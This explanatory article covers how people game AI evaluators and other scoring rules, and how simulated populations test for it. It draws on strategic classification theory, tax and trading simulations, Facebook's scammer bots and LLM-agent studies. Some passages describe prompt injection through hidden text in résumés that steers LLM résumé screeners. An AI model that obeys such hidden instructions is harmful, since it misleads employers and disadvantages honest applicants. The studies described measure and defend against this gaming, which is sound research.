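# Testing AI evaluators with simulated populations that try to game them

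## Gaming an AI evaluator, and how a simulated population tests for it

An AI evaluator is a system whose score, ranking or choice decides an outcome for the person or firm it judges. In résumé screening, for example, an employer gives a large language model a job description and a batch of résumés, and the model ranks the applicants before anyone at the company reads them. The model works from text that software extracts from each file, which can include words no human reader would notice, such as a list of skills in white letters on a white page. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text of this kind in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ.

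Gaming an evaluator means changing what it sees to get a better result without improving the quality that its owner wants to measure. For example, an applicant might hide a list of skills in a résumé without having learned any of them. Taking a course and then listing it would instead be improvement, because it raises both the score and the quality. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) makes the same distinction, between actions that enhance a person's true attributes along with the observable features and actions that enhance only the observable features.

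Gaming an evaluator does not have to involve lying. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that considers the number of books in a child's home when it admits pupils, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who find out can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

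Keeping the rule secret is an obvious but weak defence, because outsiders can often work out a rule by watching its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who already know how the system works. Designers can instead try to find out in advance what people will do once they understand the rule, for example by simulating a population of many artificial agents with differing traits who face the same evaluator and may adapt to it.

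### Score minus cost

Much of this work starts from strategic classification, the theory of decision rules whose subjects alter their features, at a cost, to obtain a better decision. Hardt and colleagues set it up as a game with two moves. The evaluator publishes a rule. Each person then looks at the rule and chooses the change that gives the highest score after subtracting the cost of making it:

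Δ(x) = argmax over y of [ f(y) − c(x, y) ]

Here x is the person's current features, and y is any set of features the person could present instead. The evaluator's output for y is f(y), and c(x, y) is the burden of changing x to y. "Argmax" means the y that makes the bracket largest, which is the person's best response, Δ(x).

In the original game, f is either 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. Someone who would be rejected will change enough to be accepted if the minimum cost of doing so is less than 2, and otherwise won't change. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) let f be a numerical score, which suits evaluators that grade or rank.

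An evaluator that anticipates gaming can raise its threshold to compensate. Suppose a school selects families by how many books they have at home, and a place is worth the price of fifty books. Every family within fifty books of the threshold will buy enough to reach it, so a school that wants homes with a hundred books has to ask for about a hundred and fifty. But then a family that already has a hundred books must buy about fifty more. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) notes that rules built to withstand gaming tend to be more conservative.

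Hardt and colleagues judge the evaluator by how well its decisions match people's original features, so their model gives no credit for a change that makes someone better qualified. Kleinberg and Raghavan thought this was a gap, since a teacher who sets an exam wants students to respond by studying. In their model, the evaluator sees features but not the effort behind them. A student can study, which raises both the test score and the homework score, or cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers online. If an hour of cheating adds more to the test score than an hour of studying, a grade based on the test alone rewards cheating. A grade that combines test and homework can make studying the better choice, because studying raises both scores.

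Such mixing has a limit. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that no rule will induce the effort an evaluator wants if people can get better features by shifting that effort into unwanted actions. Where no such shift is possible, a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce that effort.

### A worked example

Take an evaluator whose score is 0.5a + 0.5b, where a is real skill and b is only presentation. An applicant can put effort into either. Effort e costs e²/2, so each further bit costs more than the last. One unit of effort raises a by 0.5 and b by 2, since polishing a résumé is quicker than learning a trade. (The simulated applicants of Xie and colleagues face a quadratic cost of the same form, with a separate conversion rate for each feature.)

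A unit of effort on skill adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the score, and a unit on presentation adds 0.5 × 2 = 1. The applicant increases each kind of effort until its marginal cost equals what it adds to the score. With a cost of e²/2, the marginal cost at effort e is e, so the best efforts are 0.25 on skill and 1 on presentation. Skill then rises by 0.125 and presentation by 2, which raises the score by 0.0625 + 1 = 1.0625. Only 0.0625 of that rise, about 6%, comes from a genuine improvement in skill.

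If the weight on b is cut to 0.25 and the weight on a stays the same, effort on presentation falls to 0.5, presentation rises by 1, and the score rises by 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125, of which 20% is genuine. Halving the weight cuts the contribution from gaming to a quarter of what it was, because the applicant makes less effort and each unit of presentation also counts for less. Repeated retraining may push a model the same way. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the model's stability in its credit-scoring simulations to the model learning to rely less on the features applicants can manipulate.

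However, skill rose by 0.125 in both cases, so the lower weight removed gaming without increasing learning. To increase learning, the evaluator would have to put more weight on a.

The result also depends on how effort works. Suppose the applicant has a fixed number of hours, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, and each hour yields as much as the one before. The applicant then spends every hour on whatever raises the score most. With b weighted at 0.5, an hour spent on presentation adds 1 to the score and an hour spent on skill adds 0.25. Cutting the weight to 0.25 reduces the gain from presentation to 0.5, which is still larger, so the applicant spends every hour on presentation and none of the rise in score is genuine. Once the weight drops below 0.125, the applicant spends every hour on skill instead. Cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.25 therefore doesn't help at all under this assumption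 about effort, though it helps somewhat under the other, and whoever builds a simulation has to choose between them.

### From one applicant to a population

A single best response can be worked out by hand, but a simulation becomes useful when many different people respond repeatedly to an evaluator that is itself changing. *Performative Prediction* (2020) simulates a bank that scores loan applicants. The program draws a person's record from a dataset, computes that person's best response to the bank's current rule, and passes the altered record to the bank with the person's true outcome unchanged. The bank retrains on the altered records and publishes a new rule, and the loop repeats. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) reuses this simulator and explains that a single number, ε, sets how far people can change their features.

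Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, built a fuller version, also about lending. It has many competing lenders and two kinds of borrower: good ones, who would repay a loan, and bad ones, who would not. The main runs have equal numbers of good and bad borrowers. A good borrower can apply as they are or pay to strengthen the application. A bad borrower can fake a better financial position or really improve it. A loan is worth 50 to the borrower, faking costs 1, and strengthening or improving costs 5. The lender earns 10 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 50 on one that goes bad.

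Simulations differ most in what the agents know and how they learn. In the basic theory, every agent knows the rule exactly. The agents in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) have to estimate it from whatever data they can observe. Those in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) imitate the most promising of the accepted peers they can see. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) has groups that react late, so some people are still responding to the rule from several rounds ago. In Couto and colleagues' model, a strategy spreads without the borrowers computing anything, whenever it earns more than the average, as it would if people copied whoever was doing well.

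The lenders adapt in the same way. Each is either moderate or strict, and the more profitable policy spreads. One parameter sets how fast lenders change compared with borrowers. The researchers then record how many decisions were right and wrong, how many borrowers faked, and what they call the social cost, which is the share of good borrowers who paid to strengthen an application that was already good enough.

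In the baseline, moderate lenders cannot detect fakes. Strict lenders can, but they also reject good borrowers who have not strengthened their applications and bad borrowers who have improved. Every lender therefore treats faking and improving the same way, and because faking costs a fifth as much, all the bad borrowers end up faking. A moderate lender now loses 20 on the average applicant, since half of them bring in 10 and half lose it 50. Strict lenders replace the moderate ones, and good borrowers pay to strengthen their applications. Every decision is then correct, so a bank that tracked only its accuracy would see no problem, even though no bad borrower has improved and every good one bears a needless expense.

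Couto and colleagues then gave the moderate lenders the ability to detect every fake. From 96% of starting points, the population now settled with moderate lenders, good borrowers who applied as they were, and bad borrowers who improved. They concede that perfect detection is a strong assumption. They also found, counterintuitively, that lenders who retrain faster can make things worse, leaving a population in which gaming by unqualified borrowers prevails.

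### Programmed agents, LLM agents and red teaming

The borrowers in these lending studies are programmed agents, as in other agent-based models, where overall outcomes arise from the interactions of many such agents. They take very little computing power to run, and a researcher can trace exactly why the population ended up where it did. But they can only do what someone has programmed them to do, so a simulated borrower with a "fake" option can't produce a new kind of fake.

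Programmed agents can also game an evaluator more skillfully than real people would. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, showed that rational agents with perfect information produce sudden jumps in the population's overall response to a rule, and that such jumps often do not appear in practice. A simulation with such agents may predict that many people will change their behavior at once when real people would change gradually.

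An LLM agent is a large language model given a role, a goal, information and a set of actions, and often a memory of earlier rounds. It can write the résumé itself, so nobody has to list the possible tricks beforehand. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) says that LLM agents can plan, use memory and interact socially, behaviors that are hard to specify in advance with conventional rules.

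A drawback of LLM agents is that their behaviour depends on the model and the wording of its instructions. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) notes this limitation in its own simulated game, where the agents worked from a fixed prompt and did not learn from what succeeded. Researchers therefore have to check fidelity, meaning how closely simulated behaviour matches that of the people it represents, and some have begun to compare the formula, LLM agents and human subjects under the same scoring rules.

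Red teaming is the deliberate search, by people or machines, for inputs that make a system fail. An automated search can try far more inputs than a person could. Red teaming doesn't simulate a population, so it needs no assumptions about who the applicants are or what their time is worth. For the same reason, a successful attack doesn't show whether an ordinary job seeker would discover it or bother to use it.

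### Four questions

Someone about to deploy an evaluator needs to know whether a weakness exists, how many people will exploit it, how its use will change over time, and whether a remedy will hold. An answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others, as the case of hidden résumé text illustrates.

Prompt injection is text placed in a document to steer the language model that reads it. In a laboratory experiment described in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one added sentence can raise a résumé in a model's ranking, though the benefit collapses once most applicants add one. About one real résumé in a hundred carries hidden text, and in more than nine out of ten of those cases, Zhang and colleagues found only concealed professional content such as keywords, with no instruction to the model. The experiment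 could not have revealed either fact. A red team that tried only commands would be testing something few applicants do. The counts do not show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

One year's count is also a poor guide to the next. In the longer-running of Zhang and colleagues' two résumé collections, the share with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. They suspect that publicity caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, which is plausible but untested. Use of a trick may never settle. When Couto and colleagues had strict lenders tell rejected borrowers how to qualify, some runs repeated a cycle in which lenders relaxed, borrowers faked more, lenders tightened up, and borrowers went back to improving.

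Remedies also need testing, because people adapt to them too. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) analyses a detector that penalises writing with too many signs of a language model, such as certain stock words. Each writer in the model decides how much of the work to hand to the LLM and how much to edit the result. One writer might find that the LLM organises an argument well but uses too many stock phrases. Without a detector, this writer uses the LLM sparingly, because removing the phrases is not worth the effort. A heavy enough penalty forces the writer to remove them anyway, which leaves less reason to limit the LLM's role, so the writer may hand over more of the work than before. A different writer might stop using the LLM and turn in something worse, having lost what it did well.

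Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg proved that both responses can occur, the second even when the stock phrases lower quality. In their model, introducing the detector never makes the phrases more common, whether LLM use rises or falls. Word frequencies in scientific preprint abstracts follow the pattern the model predicts, rising after LLMs became available and then falling. A school that judged its detector by the number of suspicious essays could see that number drop even as its students used the LLM more.

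## Simulations before language models: Nasdaq, taxpayers and Facebook

Researchers were testing rules with adaptive agents long before language models could play job applicants. The best-documented cases concern a stock exchange, a tax schedule and a social network. Most of the rules are not AI evaluators, but they decide outcomes for people who can adapt. Many of the agents learned from the results of their actions instead of computing a best response from a formula. The real stock exchange's rule later changed, so the modellers could compare their predictions with what traders did.

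### Smaller price steps on Nasdaq

In the late 1990s, the smallest step by which share prices could move on the American stock exchange Nasdaq, called the tick size, was a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. Nasdaq was due to switch to decimal prices with a one-cent tick, though the date was uncertain, and a company called BiosGroup built an agent-based model to predict the effects. Vincent Darley and Alexander Outkin, who worked on the model, later described it in a book, *A NASDAQ Market Simulation*.

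One concern was a way of trading that the modellers called parasitic. Suppose a dealer offers to buy 1,000 shares at $20 each. A rival who bids one tick more goes to the front of the queue, because sellers take the best price first. The higher bid costs the rival an extra $62.50 if the tick is a sixteenth of a dollar, but only $10 if it is a cent. The rival also doesn't have to work out what the share is worth, since the dealer's bid already gives a good estimate. If enough people trade this way, dealers have less reason to post good prices. This is close to gaming, though the seller gets a slightly better price.

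*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes a simulated market for a single stock whose true value moves at random. Investors receive a noisy version of that value. Some trade on the gap between it and the market price, and others follow the price trend. Market makers, the dealers who quote buying and selling prices, also learn from the orders they receive and are usually better informed than the investors.

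The modellers wrote some agents' strategies by hand. Other agents used neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that bring higher rewards. Some market makers used a version called Q-learning, which continually updates its estimate of each action's value in each situation. When an agent went bankrupt, an evolutionary procedure selected the type of strategy that would replace it. Outkin explains that learning let the team study strategies that real traders had not yet discovered. This reason for using learning agents applies equally to tests of an evaluator.

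Nasdaq also gave the team unusually good data, which identified the market makers behind each trade, so the modellers could match the behaviour of individual dealers as well as overall prices and volumes. Fairly simple strategies reproduced some dealers' behaviour with a precision of 60–70%.

Nasdaq moved to decimal pricing over six weeks starting 12 March 2001, and its own economists published a study of the effects that year. Outkin used the study to check six predictions.

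| Prediction for the smaller tick | What Outkin reported afterwards |
|---|---|
| Prices follow true value less closely | Strong but indirect evidence |
| Effects on investors' wealth are ambiguous | Some types of investor did not benefit |
| Market makers change strategy abruptly | Clear support |
| The gap between the best buying and selling prices bunches more at certain values | Significant bunching of quotes |
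| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | More stepping ahead of customers' orders |
| Trading volume rises by 15% to 600% | Not on the list of confirmations |

In a later talk, *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (2019), Outkin counts five of the six predictions as correct. Some of the five were easy to get right. Almost any result would fit an ambiguous effect on wealth, and the abrupt change of strategy had already appeared in trading data from 1997, when the tick fell from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth. The prediction about parasites was riskier. In the simulation, prices strayed further from true value as the tick shrank, which Outkin attributes to parasitic strategies. In the real market, traders stepped ahead of customers' orders more often, and electronic trading networks held the best price more of the time. Outkin interprets both as signs of parasitic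 trading. That interpretation is reasonable but not independent, because Outkin helped build the model.

It is less clear whether the undercutting did harm. *Sub Penny and Queue Jumping* examines a later form of it, in which traders use separate venues to beat the public price by less than a cent. The practice was more common in Nasdaq shares than in New York Stock Exchange shares, and it was associated with better market quality in the public order book, especially for large companies. This is a correlation, and the venues differ from those of 2001, but it is a reason not to conclude that a trick is harmful because it has become common.

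The simulation also showed how easily an observer can mistake a pattern in dealers' quotes for evidence of collusion. In the 1990s, Nasdaq's dealers faced accusations of collusion and a federal investigation because their quotes bunched at certain values. The simulated dealers' quotes also bunched, even though these dealers had no means of colluding.

The Nasdaq model's results answered one of the four questions that matter before deployment, whether a weakness existed. The model also correctly predicted whether use of the trick would rise or fall, but it gave no useful estimate of how many traders would adopt it, because its range for volume, 15% to 600%, was too wide to plan around. The obvious remedy was a larger tick, but Nasdaq was moving to a smaller one.

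### Taxpayers who learn to time their income

The traders in the Nasdaq model learned to adapt to a fixed rule. In the AI Economist, a simulation by Salesforce Research, the rule also changes through learning. Zheng, Trott and colleagues described the simulation in two papers with the main title *The AI Economist*, the first in 2020 and the second, which has more scenarios, in 2021.

The simulated world is a small grid containing wood and stone. Four agents, or ten in some later runs, gather these materials, trade them and build houses for coins. The agents differ in building skill, which determines how much they earn per house. One run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a planner, which is also a neural network, sets the tax rate for each income bracket. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents.

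Each agent tries to maximise its utility, which the 2021 paper defines as

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the agent's coins after tax and L is all the labour it has done so far. The positive number η sets how quickly additional coins lose their value to someone who already has many. After every step the agent's reward is the change in u. The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which in some runs means equality multiplied by productivity. Training adjusts both kinds of network so that actions which led to higher rewards become more likely.

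Training the agents and the planner together is unstable, because a new tax changes what the agents should do, and their new behaviour changes which tax is best. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained them in stages. The agents first learned with a small penalty for working, which rose gradually, and then with taxes that were close to random, so that they had experienced many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. The researchers checked the method on a much simpler economy, where each agent decides only once how much to work. The planner's rates closely matched those given by Emmanuel Saez's formula for the best tax in that case.

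In the full economy, high-earning agents found that they could pay less tax by alternating between good years and bad ones instead of earning a steady income. As an invented example, suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 40 + 40 = 80. An agent that earns nothing in the first year and 200 coins in the second pays 40 + 10 = 50. If the two rates were swapped, the steady earner would pay 10 + 10 = 20 and the other would pay 10 + 40 = 50, so alternating would increase the tax.

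In the simulation, Zheng and colleagues likewise saw income shifting under the Saez schedule and the planner's own schedule, both of which have rates that fall over part of the income range. They did not see it under a simplified version of the US federal schedule, whose rates only rise.

In the 2020 experiments, the planner's tax schedule scored 16% higher than Saez's, the next best, on equality times productivity, the measure the planner was trained on. The federal schedule scored lower than both, even though nobody gamed it. Gaming lowered the planner's score, but by less than its schedule gained elsewhere. An evaluator's owner who counts only instances of gaming could therefore reject the better rule.

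The 2021 paper also found effects that pass from one agent to another. When the tax rate rose on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder, who reached that bracket, bought less wood and stone, and the price of both fell. The two least skilled agents earned less, although neither ever reached the bracket. Calculating each agent's best response separately would miss this, which is one of the better arguments for simulating a whole population.

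#### The same game with people

Zheng and colleagues then had people play a simplified version of the game. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each group played four five-minute rounds, normally one under each of four tax systems, and players earned a bonus in proportion to their utility. The researchers removed trading, because no interface they tried was usable enough, and made building the only action that counted as labour. They also scaled the tax brackets down by a factor of three, because people produced less than the trained agents.

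A fixed schedule taken from the AI experiments did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity. In a second batch of rounds, it did significantly better than all the alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer players. So the AI schedule's advantage partly carried over to people, but its 16% lead over Saez's did not. Both measures cover the whole group, so they don't show whether anyone moved income from one tax period to another. The screen displayed the current tax rate and the time left in the period, which is much of the information players would have needed to do so.

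The players also blocked one another's way to the wood and stone, and sometimes trapped a rival in a corner, which the agents had not learned to do. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of trading, since players have less to lose by shutting out a neighbour they can't trade with. They also suspect that people expect blocking to work. The blocking made productivity vary widely from round to round.

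The AI Economist is good evidence that a certain kind of tax schedule has a weakness, and that rates that rise with income remove it. A simulation of four taxpayers is too small to show how many people would exploit the weakness. The experiment with human participants tested how the tax systems ranked, not how people gamed them. Zheng and colleagues write that their results are not ready to be used in real policy.

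### Evasion schemes and audits that evolve together

In *Detecting Tax Evasion* (2016), Erik Hemberg, Una-May O'Reilly and colleagues simulated schemes that tax authorities regard as abusive. Their program keeps two populations. One contains sequences of transactions between a taxpayer and partnerships the taxpayer controls. The other contains audit score sheets, which assign points to particular kinds of transaction that an auditor could observe.

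In each generation, the program tests the two populations against each other. A scheme does well if it leaves little tax to pay and attracts few audit points, and a score sheet does well if it gives high scores to the schemes that avoid the most tax. The program copies the successful members of both populations with small random changes and discards the rest.

The researchers tried this on a known scheme, in which a taxpayer passes an asset through a chain of partnerships to raise its recorded cost, so that selling it appears to yield little profit. The two populations adapted to each other in cycles. A scheme spread until the score sheets covered it, then another replaced it and the auditors shifted their attention. Couto and colleagues' lenders and borrowers went through a similar cycle in some runs.

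This design is meant to study how gaming changes over time and whether a remedy lasts, which the AI Economist's tax schedules address only indirectly. It suggests that an audit rule tuned to last year's schemes will work only for a limited time. Finding a scheme that the authorities already know shows that the search works, but not which scheme real taxpayers will try next. It also doesn't show how soon they will try it, because a generation in the program has no fixed length in months or years.

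### Facebook's scammer bots

Every simulation so far replaces the real system with a simplified model. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a Facebook simulation named as a smaller version of the World Wide Web. WW instead runs bots on the company's actual software, which has hundreds of millions of lines of code. When one bot sends another a friend request, the request passes through the same back-end code as a real one. The bots call the underlying functions directly rather than using the screens that people see.

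The engineers therefore had to keep the bots away from real users. Each bot uses a test account, and a layer of software between the bot and the platform, which they call the mechanism, limits what the bot can see and do. Read-only bots may look at real data because they can't change anything. For bots that also act, part of the solution is to generate large artificial networks of accounts for them to operate in. Privacy settings separate the test accounts from real ones, and other controls keep the bots' activity out of the company's usage statistics.

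Simulating a scam in WW requires at least two bots. The scammer bot learns by reinforcement and is rewarded for finding suitable targets. The target bot follows fixed rules meant to reproduce how a likely victim behaves. Ahlgren and colleagues withhold the details of how Facebook impedes scammers because scammers could read them.

The mechanism layer also lets engineers test a remedy without changing Facebook's code. They can change what the scammer can see, for instance by hiding likely victims, and measure how much harder its task becomes. A program can search through many such changes for ones that hinder scammers while ordinary users notice little or nothing. Facebook doesn't need to identify the scammers to make these changes. The same idea could help someone who runs an evaluator and can't tell gamed applications from honest ones, but can change what applicants see or submit.

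How realistic the bots must be depends on the purpose. Facebook's engineers found that bots could reveal some faults in Messenger just by sending each other messages regularly, because the faults showed up as a drop in the number sent. Scams are harder to simulate. Ahlgren and colleagues say that work on harmful behaviour needs reasonably faithful bad actors and bots that respond to them as normal users would. They list this as an open problem, along with the arms race in which scammers learn to get around each new safeguard.

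Mark Harman, one of the engineers, told reporters that the bots needed only the "high-level statistical properties" of real users, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook details the AI simulation tool it built* (2020). Such averages may be enough for testing software, but they are a weak basis for predicting scams, because scammers are a small minority who look for things to do that the average user never does. Mike Cook, an AI researcher outside the company, told the same outlet that human behaviour can't be modelled and that testers should concentrate on what they can measure. He thought bots that roam a copy of the network pressing buttons were a great way to find bugs.

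The results Facebook later published fit Cook's description. In July 2020, Meta's *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* (2020) still described the project as research-only. *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) reported on a tool for testing the simulator itself. About half of all online tests had given inconsistent results from one run to the next, and an offline mode reduced that to zero. Any simulation needs to be consistent, but a consistent simulator can still model people's behavior incorrectly.

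The clearest measurements come from Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations*. They let test users build up a history of posts, friendships and messages in WW, then had an automatic testing tool explore Meta's apps through those accounts and through empty ones. Across ten versions of each app, the accounts with histories exposed 560 distinct crashes and the empty ones 260, an increase of 115%. Facebook for Android accounted for 266 of the 300 additional crashes, and in the other four apps the increase was between 21% and 29%. Over the ten versions, the accounts with histories also exposed every crash that the empty ones did.

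Engineers can easily verify a crash by reproducing it on the real software. The only way to test a prediction about scammers is to deploy the safeguard and watch what real scammers do. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, a 2021 account of WW, still lists validating the simulation's outcomes as a research challenge. WW was built to find weaknesses and try out remedies. It demonstrably finds weaknesses that cause crashes, but the published measurements don't establish whether it can do either job for scams. Scammer bots that earn a reward for every target also can't show how many people would take up scamming.

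### Actions that nobody programmed

Programmed agents can take only the actions their designers give them, but they can combine those actions in surprising ways. The taxpayers in the AI Economist could decide when to build a house, and during training they learned to use this choice to shift income between years, which nobody had programmed them to do.

But no taxpayer in that simulation could emigrate, and none could hide income, because the program taxed whatever the agent had earned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on the absence of such responses. This is a particular problem for judging remedies. A schedule with rising rates stops income shifting in the game, but a real high earner facing that schedule might under-report income, and the simulation would still show no gaming.

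Hemberg and colleagues' program is limited in a similar way. A formal grammar fixes which transactions a scheme may contain, so evolution can produce sequences of them that nobody has tried, but not new financial instruments. The simplest bots in WW pick at random from a predefined set of actions, and even bots that learn can act only through the mechanism.

Outkin's 2019 talk lists ways real traders can depart from a model. They may discover a strategy nobody foresaw, stop trading, or move to a different market. They may also change the game itself by capturing the regulator or setting up a trading venue with its own rules. The traders who undercut public prices by less than a cent used venues that allowed it, so the official one-cent tick constrained prices less than it appeared to.

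A designer can add each new trick to the list once someone notices it, but real users have usually found it by then. Even a complete list doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. The agents in the AI Economist could move around the map and build houses that others couldn't walk through, so they could have blocked a rival, but they didn't learn to do this as people did.

The difficulty grows when the evaluator reads text. A tax schedule responds to one number, and an expert can list many of the ways to change that number. But an applicant can write anything in a résumé, so no list of actions could cover every possibility.

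## Applicants facing a scoring rule: theory, language models and people

Theoretical applicants, LLM agents and people are easiest to compare when the scoring rule is a weighted sum of a few features, because all three then choose from the same short list of actions. Researchers have studied each under rules of this kind, where changing a feature takes effort. The tasks differ too much for an exact numerical comparison, but the studies can still test an assumption behind much of the theory, that people find and make the change with the largest net benefit.

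### Advice from language models

Xie and colleagues trained scoring rules on five public datasets, covering hiring, loan approval, law school, personal income and public assistance. Each rule multiplies a person's features by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 simulated people and calculated how each would respond, first if they made the theoretically best choice and then if they followed advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.

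As in the worked example earlier, effort e on a feature costs e²/2. It changes the feature by w × e, where w is that feature's conversion value. If the person expects the score to rise by g for each unit of the feature, the best effort is

e = w × g

and the feature then moves by w² × g. Doubling the conversion value therefore quadruples the movement. The paper's text at one point treats features with larger values as harder to change, but its formula makes them easier. The values fit the formula: in hiring, previous salary and self-reported years of coding have a value of 2, while education and number of computer skills have a value of 1.

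Xie and colleagues call education and computer skills causal because changing them changes whether the applicant is qualified. They count effort on these features as improvement and effort on the non-causal features, previous salary and years of coding, as gaming.

A causal change is not always worth encouraging. In the public assistance setting, income is causal because earning less actually makes a person eligible. The theoretical agents put nearly all their effort into lowering their incomes, and the study counts this as a gain in qualification.

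The language models had less information than the theoretical agents. Each prompt contained one person's features and an instruction to act as an adviser, such as a career adviser. It stated the cost of effort and defined the reward as the increase in the chance of success, but left out the scoring rule and the conversion values. The model had to reply with only a direction and an amount of effort for each feature.

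| Average rise in score | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

In four of the settings, at least one model came close to the theoretical gain or exceeded it. Advice that ignores the cost of effort can produce a higher score than the best response does. Xie and colleagues say that the models sometimes recommended effort that cost more than it gained.

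The theoretical agents also put in too much effort. They estimate the effect of their effort from the slope of the score, which the researchers rescale to a standard length. Rescaling preserves the direction in which the agents should move but loses the information about how much effort is worthwhile. By the study's own cost formula, the theoretical efforts cost about 0.5 in every setting, but in the income setting they raise the score by only 0.023, so anyone who really faced that cost would do better to do nothing. The comparison is therefore more informative about which features people would change than about how hard they would try.

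The language models usually spread effort more evenly than the theoretical agents did. In hiring, the theoretical agents put 0.987 units of effort into computer skills and almost none into anything else. GPT-5 recommended 0.676 on computer skills and 0.383 on education, and GPT-4o recommended slightly more on education than on computer skills. GPT-4o also gave applicants the sensible-sounding advice to raise their previous salary and years of coding, which slightly lowered their scores under this rule. In law school admissions, GPT-5 spread effort less evenly than the theoretical agents, putting nearly all of it into the admission test.

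Under the theory, all 1,000 people in a setting get the same advice because the weights are the same for everyone, but the models' advice varied from person to person.

#### The loan rule

The loan results matter most to anyone testing an evaluator. The theoretical agents put most of their effort into taking on more real-estate loans, a non-causal feature that the trained rule rewarded. Their scores rose by 0.095 but their qualification rose by only 0.001, so almost all of the gain came from gaming. The language models had no way to detect this quirk. They gave conventional financial advice, such as raising income and reducing debt, and the borrowers who followed GPT-5 gained only 0.002. A bank that had tested its rule with GPT-5 agents alone would have concluded that borrowers could hardly game it.

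Xie and colleagues ran a second version in which a neural network, more complicated than the bank's rule, determined who was really qualified. GPT-5's advice now improved borrowers' qualification by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response. But the advice still raised their scores by only 0.002, so the bank's scores barely reflected the improvement.

#### Missing from the design

The study has no human data, and Xie and colleagues leave a comparison with real people to future work. Their simulated people also follow the advice exactly and respond only once. This one-step design is common in the field. Couto and colleagues, whose own lenders and borrowers keep adapting, criticise it. Over several rounds, borrowers might notice that people with more real-estate loans were getting accepted, and the loan rule would then look much less safe.

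The models also couldn't suggest anything beyond the listed features. An applicant who wants to look more experienced could practise, lie about the number of years, or hide keywords in the résumé file, but the models could reply only with an amount of effort and an instruction to increase years of coding. Since they gave no explanation, the results don't show whether they were recommending practice or dishonesty.

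### People who misread a rule they can see

Xie and colleagues' language models had to guess the rule. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies people who can see the rule's weights but may misjudge them.

In their model, a person chooses the best response to the weights as they appear to that person. One way to describe the distortion is a formula from the economist Drazen Prelec,

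p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ)

where z is a true weight and p(z) is how large it seems. When γ is 1, people see the weights correctly. When γ is lower, large weights seem smaller than they are and small weights seem larger.

To test this, the researchers recruited 100 participants through Prolific, an online panel, in September 2024, with quotas to match the US population on education and gender. Each participant advised a relative on how to spend ten hours preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart showed how much weight the system gave each part of the application. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its mark by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

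Participants saw either two parts or four, with weights that were either similar or very different. With similar weights, most people found a best answer (21 of 27 with two parts and 14 of 25 with four). With very different weights, only 5 of 24 did with two parts and 1 of 24 with four.

In the version with two unequal parts, the best plan was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. Participants spent an average of 2.13 hours too few on the résumé. The Prelec formula can produce an error of almost this size. For example, if the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and γ is 0.64, the upper limit that Ebrahimi and colleagues estimated for this group, a participant sees the résumé's weight as about 0.64 and the cover letter's as about 0.36. A fifth hour on the résumé then seems to be worth 2.5 × 0.64 = 1.6, and a first hour on the cover letter 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The participant therefore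 spends four hours on each part before putting the last two into the résumé, which gets six hours instead of eight.

With the same illustrative weights, the best plan raises the total by 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25 points, and the mistaken plan raises it by 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 20 = 23.75 points, only 5% less. So a simulation could predict people's scores quite well and still be wrong about what they did to get them.

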